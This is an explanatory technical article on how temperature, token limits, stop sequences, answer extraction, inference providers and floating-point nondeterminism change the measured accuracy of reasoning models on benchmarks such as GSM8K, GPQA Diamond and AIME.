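# How decoding settings, token limits, answer parsing and API errors change the measured accuracy of reasoning models

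## What a reasoning-model benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and others use them to rank models. Reasoning models, which write out long working before their final answer, are scored the same way. But the score also depends on the settings and software used in the test, so it can change while the model stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.08% (one right answer out of 1,319) on a set of school mathematics problems when each response was limited to 8 tokens (short pieces of text), and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024, with everything else unchanged.

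Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as a nest of functions:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

$D$ is the dataset, $P$ turns each question into a prompt, $I$ is inference (running the model on the prompt), $E$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A$ aggregates them into one number. The model is used only in $I$, and everything else is a choice by whoever built the benchmark, ran it or hosted the model. Berriche and colleagues divided the stages after the dataset into nine settings and looked for each one in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In 44 of the 72 cases, they could not reproduce what the benchmark does from the documentation alone.

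### One question from prompt to score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example of a training problem from GSM8K, the benchmark in Verma's experiment: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many does she sell altogether? She sells 24 in May, so the answer is 72.

A program called a harness reads this question from a file, sends it to the model, collects the response and scores it. Before sending the question, the harness wraps it in a prompt template, which typically tells the model to think step by step and put the answer in a certain form. The chat format then adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the harness also runs the tools, shortens the history and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*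 (2026) argues that the score then measures the harness and model together.

Even simple benchmarks have no standard template. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many evaluations itself, compared four public harnesses on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Only two of them prompt the model to think step by step, and their default temperatures (the setting that governs how randomly the model picks its words) are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Prompt wording therefore probably matters little for a modern reasoning model on a plain question-and-answer test, though this evidence comes from one model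 on one benchmark.

Along with the prompt, the harness sends request parameters such as temperature and the completion limit, which is the maximum number of tokens the response may contain. For reasoning models, there is often also a reasoning effort parameter, a named level that sets how much work the model does before answering. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", but the accepted levels and the default differ by model. If the harness omits the parameter, the model uses its default level, which the evaluator may not know.

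The request now reaches an inference engine, the software that runs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and produces text. The engine cuts the prompt into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. From all the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. These numbers are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier continuation, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

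$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has written "48 + 24 =" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can come next, with these invented logits: 9 for "72", 6 for "62" and 5 for "82". Their probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Greedy decoding always picks "72". Random sampling picks one of the wrong numbers about once in sixteen attempts. Raising the temperature makes these errors more frequent by evening out the probabilities before the draw, and lowering it does the opposite.

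The engine appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, so each token depends on all the earlier ones. A small disturbance can therefore change the rest of the response. If "62" slips in, the model may later correct the mistake, but the response will no longer be the same. A response of several thousand tokens has several thousand places where such a change can happen, and *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) points out that a single flipped token early on can lead to entirely different text.

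Reasoning models routinely write responses of that length. The clips problem needs only a few lines, but OpenAI says the working-out ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists 1,760 tokens per question in its *GPQA Diamond* results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model without a reasoning phase, and 32,670 for the reasoning model DeepSeek V4.

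Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working out a problem. The model produces them by the same process as the final answer, and a marker or a field in the response separates the two. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, returns the reasoning and the final answer in separate fields. OpenAI does not show the reasoning text, but it charges for it as output and counts it against the completion limit. A model can therefore use up the whole limit on reasoning, and the evaluator then pays for a response with no visible answer.

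The stop reason, a field that records why generation ended, shows whether that has happened. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists seven values, including a natural end, the completion limit, a full context window (the most text the model can take in at once) and a refusal. A refusal counts as a successful response, but a failed request returns an error code and has no stop reason. Any of these outcomes can leave the harness with an empty answer, and if the harness stores only the text, its records won't show which one occurred.

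Generation can also end at a stop sequence, a string that the evaluator chooses in advance. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, uses a newline as its stop sequence, which is sensible if the expected response is a single letter. But the reasoning model Qwen3.6 wrote a newline early in its reasoning, so the engine stopped generation before the model gave an answer. The score rose by 85.9 percentage points when Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped the reasoning before looking for the answer.

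A rule called the extractor then picks the final answer out of the response. A rule that takes the last number finds 72 in "The answer is 72" but 2 in "Natalia sold 72 clips over the 2 months". For multiple-choice questions, the rule usually looks for a fixed phrase followed by a letter. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so the older model Yi-34B-Chat averages 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A grader then compares the extracted answer with the answer key. The grader may be a test for an exact match, a program that treats 72 and 72.0 as the same number, or a second language model.

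The last step is an average. In the simplest case it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{N}$$

where somebody has to decide whether $N$ includes the questions that produced no readable answer, or no response at all. Evaluators who run the benchmark several times average over the runs too; Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, most of the very large effects were failures limited to particular models. The stop sequence caused such a failure in one of the ten models. Switching between extraction rules changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Small shifts can still change the rankings of models with similar scores. When Berriche and colleagues reran everything under a common harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. They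 acknowledge that their own harness also involves choices, and they tested only cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Where the model runs

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An evaluator can run the model on their own machines (self-hosting) and choose the engine, its version and the hardware, or pay a provider that runs the model and sells access through an API. A router passes each request on to one of several providers. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026, of which 121 were self-hosted, 51 were managed platforms and 28 were routers or aggregators. They used only self-hosted engines in their experiments because the other two kinds contain components that an outsider cannot see or hold fixed. Even among these engines, switching from one to another changed one model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points with the same weights, prompts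 and decoding settings.

Evaluators can access a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, only through its developer or the developer's partners. They can set the parameters the API accepts but can't change the rest. The developer usually runs an official service and has a strong incentive to run it well, but evaluators have little chance of checking what it does. An open-weight model gives evaluators more control but also more ways to get the setup wrong. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

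### The benchmarks that recur

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so even a model that solves every sound problem may score slightly below 100%.

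GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. It includes only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right. Top models have little room left to improve on it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong American school students. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), it has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy and lucky guesses rare. Evaluators often combine a year's two exams into a set of 30 questions.

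*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In the original method, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the harness compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The model has no chance to write out its reasoning, so evaluators of reasoning models generally let it write a response and then extract a letter.

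| Benchmark | Test questions | Form of answer | One question moves the score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | number | 0.08 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four letters | 0.51 points |
| AIME, one exam | 15 | whole number, 0 to 999 | 6.67 points |
| AIME, two exams | 30 | whole number, 0 to 999 | 3.33 points |
| MMLU | 14,079 | one of four letters | 0.007 points |

These step sizes hold for a single run over the full set. On the Vals AI leaderboard of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond by 95.45% to 95.20%, a gap equal to half a question. On a single AIME exam, one response lost to a timeout lowers the score by more than six points.

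### Two things a score can measure

A benchmark score may be meant to show **capability**, which is what the model can do with suitable settings: enough tokens to finish, an answer format it can handle, and another try when a request fails. It may instead be meant to show **performance under stated limits**, which is what a user gets from a particular service with a given token limit, waiting time and output format. Verma's 0.08% for Qwen3-8B accurately measures what someone would get from that model with eight tokens per answer, but it is worthless as a measure of whether the model can do school arithmetic.

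The right way to handle a failed request can depend on whether the score is meant to measure the provider or the model. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, because reliability was part of what it wanted to measure. For the model scores on its benchmarking hub, it normally makes sure no errors remain before publishing them.

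Capability is the harder of the two to define, because someone has to decide which settings are suitable. Epoch AI warns, in discussing agent benchmarks, that tuning settings separately for each model risks optimizing for the test and makes models hard to compare. Identical settings are also a problem, because a limit that is generous for one model may cut another off. Whether formatting should count is also disputed. Berriche and colleagues did not penalize superficial deviations because they found that none of their eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting, but a user who feeds the answers into another program may care mostly about format.

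A benchmark score depends partly on the time limit. Vals AI lists DeepSeek V4 at 89.39% on GPQA Diamond with a latency of 15 minutes, while the default timeout in Epoch AI's provider tests was 10 minutes. Under that timeout, many of DeepSeek V4's right answers would presumably have arrived too late to count. The lower score would have been correct for a user who cannot wait more than 10 minutes.

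## How temperature zero affects reasoning accuracy

Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token becomes likelier still. For two tokens, only the gap between them matters:

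$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

Suppose a model has finished a reasoning step and can begin the next sentence with "So" (logit 5.0) or "Wait" (logit 4.4). These logits are invented, but such near-ties are common in long reasoning.

| Temperature | Gap divided by $T$ | "So" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| approaching 0 | grows without limit | 100% | 0% |

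At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so inference engines skip sampling and take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks "So" every time, even though "Wait" has a probability of more than a third at $T = 1$.

Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the clips problem, the three candidates had probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so a top-p of 0.95 would keep the first two and drop the third. Both filters help exclude stray tokens, but they work less well at very high temperatures. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that coding agents at $T = 1.5$ produced an average of 15 malformed actions per episode with top-k and 6.6 with top-p.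 A stricter filter reduced the average to 0.08.

### Why evaluators use temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so in principle every run gives the same score and evaluators need only one. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) uses one run for greedy decoding and three for each sampled setting. If the score is fixed, a model also cannot rank higher because of a lucky draw.

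Small numerical variations can change a model's output even at temperature zero, so runs are not fully repeatable. Some APIs also ignore or reject the setting. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, requested temperature zero wherever it could, but only two of its models ran at zero.

Some models score higher at temperature zero. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model without reasoning training, on a round-trip task with tree-structured expressions. Accuracy was 35.7% at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0, with the largest drop on the most deeply nested expressions. A single wrong symbol can make an expression incorrect, and a model that does not check its work is unlikely to fix it.

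Evaluation harnesses have different default temperatures. In Epoch AI's comparison, the lowest was 0, which EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness uses for models accessed through an API, and the highest was 1.0, which OpenAI's published script for gpt-oss uses. An evaluator who accepts the defaults will therefore run the same reasoning model with greedy decoding in one harness and random sampling in another.

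### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe how OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, got stuck in a loop on an AIME problem under greedy decoding. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly paired to form six two-letter words, with the letters in each word in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the last word in the sorted list contains a G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then restated endlessly that each word is a sorted pair of letters.

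Greedy decoding makes no random draws that could break such a pattern. The text before each repetition is almost identical to the text before the previous one, so the most probable next token is usually the same too, and the response continues to the completion limit. Suppose the model repeats a passage whenever it writes "So" and leaves the loop whenever it writes "Wait", with the logits from the table above. After ten passes, it would still be looping in about 4% of cases at $T = 0.6$, in about 98% at $T = 0.1$, and in all cases at $T = 0$.

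Real loops are harder to leave because, as Pipis and colleagues observed, the model puts more and more probability on continuing the repetition as the text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where uncertainty over the next token fell towards zero when a loop began. The paper also found that the model repeats ideas before it repeats wording, with many sentences that start with "But" or "Wait". Random sampling therefore probably helps most before the wording repeats, when several continuations are still likely.

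Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in what the model learned. Many small reasoning models are distilled, meaning developers train them on the written reasoning of a larger model, the teacher. Suppose at some point the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the right next step from four wrong ones, training spreads the 70% evenly over all five, leaving 14% for each. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time because it is the most likely single option, even though the student gives moving on a total probability of 70%.

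To test this explanation, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a puzzle in which only one of five branches is the right path. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. A second version removed the hard choice, and all branches appeared equally often in the training examples. The trained model still gave some branches slightly higher probabilities, and these differences persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches and solved only 44% of cases. At every positive temperature tested, the model solved about 99%.

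In the first puzzle, a higher temperature shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about chance. Accuracy rose well above chance only when the training examples also included visits to wrong branches. Even then, the model's solutions at $T = 1$ were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a "stopgap". They also warn that the puzzle is much simpler than real reasoning, where several causes may act at once.

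### How common loops are

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They mention no compression of the models. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature zero for eight of the nine models.

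| Model | Looping responses at $T = 0$ |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

All the models looped less as the temperature rose. Within a family, the larger models looped less, and QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models, looped far less than its students. Most models looped more often on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

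Other researchers have seen similar behavior in newer models. In *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026), a study of faster text generation, greedy responses from Qwen3-8B ran to a 16,384-token limit on 36% to 38% of AIME problems. Sampled responses almost never did, and on the much easier GSM8K every greedy response ended normally. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write programs that build 3D objects, tested two models from the Gemini 3 generation at temperature zero. The reasoning of the small Flash Lite model grew to about 63,000 tokens per item, while that of the larger Pro model did not grow this way.

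Loops also occur at ordinary temperatures on some tasks. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 tasks likely to cause loops, including long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With default settings and reasoning switched on, models accessed through APIs looped in 4.7% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 23.4% (MiMo-V2-Flash) of cases. The same models hardly ever looped on AIME 2025. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at $T = 1$ in the open-weight models.

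### What loops cost in accuracy

A loop that starts before the model has found an answer makes the response useless, but one that starts afterwards may not lower the score, so loop rates don't directly measure lost points. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, often solves the problem and then endlessly repeats that it will now present the answer, which is probably why it loops more on easy problems than on hard ones.

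Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, measured both accuracy and loops, but only in heavily compressed versions of Qwen3 that store each weight in 2 bits instead of the usual 16. They ran each model greedily (at temperature 0) and at the recommended temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Model (2-bit) | Temperature | Accuracy | Loops | Hit the limit | Mean length in tokens |
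|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

The benchmark in this comparison is unnamed, but the scores at temperature 0.6 match those for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If it was MATH-500, the number of the 32B model's responses that hit the token limit fell from 131 to 66, and the number of correct answers rose from 303 to 325. The drop in truncated responses is far too large to be chance. The gain in accuracy is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single run and a score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

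Accuracy probably rose less because some truncated responses already counted as correct. Alimaskina and colleagues scored the last boxed answer in each response, or the last number if there was no boxed answer. In the 8B model's greedy run, only 2% of responses ended before the token limit, so at least 14 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy came from truncated responses.

Raising the temperature barely changed the 8B model's accuracy. The uncompressed version scores 92.4% on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.6, so compression to 2-bit weights caused most of the loss in accuracy. The 32B model's 4.4-point gain can't be used to predict how much an uncompressed model would gain, because compression itself makes loops more frequent.

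### What developers recommend

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, a guide for users of its testing software, lists settings for four model families, all with a top-p of 0.95. The last two rows of the table come from other sources.

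| Model | Temperature | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron | 0.6 | none given |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.6 | none given |
| Qwen 230B | 0.6 | 20 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.8 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 | none given |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | 1.4 | none given |

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* "strongly" recommends keeping temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. For developers who set a low temperature on older Gemini models to get deterministic output, the guide recommends removing the setting when they switch to Gemini 3. Google repeats the warning in its prompting guide for cloud customers.

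Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran it at a temperature of 1.4 because its developers suggest that value.

An evaluator who sets every model's temperature to zero therefore runs all six outside their recommended range. No single positive temperature suits them all either, since 0.6, for example, follows the advice for Qwen but not for Gemini 3. If the score is meant to measure capability, each developer's recommended setting is the more natural choice, as long as the evaluator reports it.

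### Where temperature matters little

For many models that do not loop, temperature barely changes the average score. *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand step-by-step procedures, ran Gemini 3 Flash at temperatures of 0 and 1, and most of the main scores differed by at most 1.5 points. Temperature affected the format of the answers more. On a task that asks for steps in the right order, 440 outputs were unreadable at temperature 0, compared with 57 at temperature 1. *3DCodeBench* also found no clear difference in the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Flash at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0.

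Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond supports the same conclusion, since neither prompt nor temperature made a significant difference. The model ran at high reasoning effort, so any tendency to loop should have had plenty of opportunity to appear. But a single run at 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the test makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed one of a few points.

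Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per question from Qwen3-4B at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and average accuracy hardly changed on any of five benchmarks. They suggest that most questions are either easy enough to solve at any temperature or too hard to solve at all. They mention turning on the model's thinking mode only for a separate comparison, so the main result may be based on shorter responses than a reasoning model would normally produce.

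Temperature can also change which questions a model solves without changing its average accuracy. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wu and colleagues pooled the attempts from all temperatures, that share rose to 73.3%. The larger number of attempts does not seem to explain the gain, because the model solved no more problems in 13,312 attempts at a single temperature than in 1,024. Temperature thus affected which hard problems the model could occasionally solve, but these successes were too rare to change the average.

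Greedy decoding is also useful in controlled comparisons. Pape and colleagues used it to measure how much the inference engine alone changes a score, without added noise from random sampling. They ran every configuration with twelve seeds (starting values for the random number generator), and on GSM8K and GPQA most engines returned exactly the same score each time, which made differences between engines easy to see. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding can cause repetition in some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which they tested. They checked their conclusion at $T = 0.7$ and still found substantial differences between engines.

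That check is important because a new inference engine or compressed weights could cause more responses to loop under greedy decoding but make little difference under sampling. A greedy comparison would then correctly detect a change, but overstate it for anyone who uses the model at its recommended temperature.

### One greedy run and many sampled runs

Greedy and sampled scores measure different things, even on the same questions. In a greedy run, each question $i$ has a single outcome $g_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under sampling, each question has a probability $q_i(T)$ that a response drawn at temperature $T$ is right. Over $N$ questions, the two scores are

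$$A_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(T)$$

Suppose a model can approach a question in three ways. When sampling at $T = 1$, it takes the first 40% of the time and always gets the wrong answer. It takes each of the other two 30% of the time and always gets the right one. Sampling is therefore right 60% of the time, while greedy decoding follows the first approach and scores 0. If only the first approach worked, greedy decoding would score 1 and sampling would be right 40% of the time. Over a whole benchmark, such differences may cancel out, as they seem to for Gemini 3 Flash. Loops only lower accuracy, because they make the model certain to fail questions that it could often solve.

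Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the complete response may not be the most probable one, because a likely first token can lead to a series of unlikely ones.

A single sampled run also estimates $A_T$, but with more noise. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise from the random draws, and Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times. Repeating a greedy run mostly returns the same $g_i$, so it does not bring the score closer to $A_T$. A greedy score can therefore look very precise and still be several points away from the accuracy that users get at the recommended temperature.

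## Why identical requests at temperature zero give different answers

Temperature zero removes the random draws, but the logits can still differ slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can change when the order of the additions changes. These small differences sometimes change the final answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits. It can store 1,000 and 1,010 but nothing in between, so

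$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

In the first sum, each 4 is too small to change the stored number. In the second, the two 4s make 8, which is enough to round the stored number up. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

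Real computers use binary digits, and the number format determines how many they keep.

| Format | Binary digits kept after the first | Gap between neighboring values from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 7 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000019 |

Evaluators commonly run models in BF16, which takes half the memory of FP32 but is much less precise than either FP32 or FP16. Computing each logit takes a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digit at many steps.

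### How other users' traffic changes the order

An inference engine usually computes the next token for many requests at once, as a batch, to make better use of the GPU. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, add up the numbers in whatever way is fastest for the size of the batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so a kernel may split each sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order in which the numbers are added.

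The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same request sent twice may therefore produce slightly different logits, even though no information passes from one request to another.

Horace He argues that thread timing, a common alternative explanation, plays no part in ordinary inference, though he accepts that it can change the order of addition in some GPU programs. A GPU runs many threads in parallel, and the order would vary at random if each thread added its part to a shared total as soon as it finished. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the order to thread scheduling. But computing a model's next token normally doesn't use this kind of addition, called an atomic add, because engineers have found equally fast methods that always combine the parts in the same order. In a simple test, multiplying the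 same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit. When Horace He multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, the result for that row changed.

On this account, a server that received the same set of requests again would return identical outputs. Individual users see variation because they don't control the other requests in the batch. Making the kernels batch-invariant, so that the result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch, would remove this variation.

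Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 responses to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, using Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, with reasoning switched off. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

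The experiment uses a single prompt, but it is strong evidence against thread timing as the cause, since the new kernels ran on an equally parallel GPU. Other results are consistent with this. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through small models twice on its own before running it in a batch, and the two solo runs always agreed on the most likely token. In their summary of the final version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues describe kernels that reorder additions according to the shape of the problem, which is close to Horace He's account.

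Answers can differ even without requests from other users. Engines sometimes process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one (prefix caching). Suppose a kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks for 128 tokens, but if 80 of those tokens are already cached and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks plus two. The kernel then splits the sums at different points. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that only the reuse of cached results can change the arithmetic.

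### How a rounding difference changes the text

If the logits in the earlier example are 20.02 for "So" and 20.05 for "Wait", both round to 20.0 in BF16, where the next value up is 20.125. The engine then has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Suppose that token is "So". In a different batch, the additions happen in another order, and the logit for "Wait" is 20.07 before rounding. That is above the halfway point of 20.0625, so it rounds up to 20.125 and the engine chooses "Wait". In FP16, "Wait" would have had the higher logit both times.

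Some engines convert the logits to a higher-precision format before choosing a token, but this does not undo the rounding in earlier layers. Yuan and colleagues report a BF16 run in which two responses to the same question diverged where one chose "know" and the other chose "have". In the first response, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second to a tie.

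After the split, each response continues from its own text, and the later differences no longer have anything to do with rounding.

Small numerical differences don't change most tokens because the leading candidate is too far ahead. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They compared its choices when it processed fixed texts alone and in a batch of 32, over 32,640 positions. In FP16, the most likely token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. The gap between the top two logits was below 0.05 at all 62, and only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. In a separate comparison of formats, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

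A rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long response. If each token independently had that chance of changing, a 100-token answer would be unchanged about 83% of the time, a 1,000-token answer about 15% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Real near-ties are not independent, and the rate varies with the model and format, so these figures only illustrate why length matters.

The same rounding differences affect sampling at higher temperatures, although the text would vary there even without them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely move token probabilities near 0 or 1 but have a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8. This is because the softmax is more sensitive to logit changes at intermediate probabilities. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's logit by 0.1 lifts its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but only from 99% to 99.1%.

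An evaluator who tests only one text length or batch size can wrongly conclude that a setup is deterministic. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran an instruction-tuned version of the same small model in BF16 on texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 or 16 changed the logit gap at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes made any difference. The kernels apparently happened to add in the same order at those sizes.

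### What batch-invariant kernels cost

To make a model batch-invariant, engineers have to keep the order of addition constant in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention was harder. A typical kernel splits a sum into more or fewer parts depending on how busy the GPU is, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

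Thinking Machines Lab timed the result with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, for 1,000 responses of 90 to 110 tokens each.

| Configuration | Time | Relative to default |
|---|---|---|
| Default vLLM | 26 seconds | 1.0 |
| Batch-invariant, first version | 55 seconds | 2.1 |
| Batch-invariant, improved attention kernel | 42 seconds | 1.6 |

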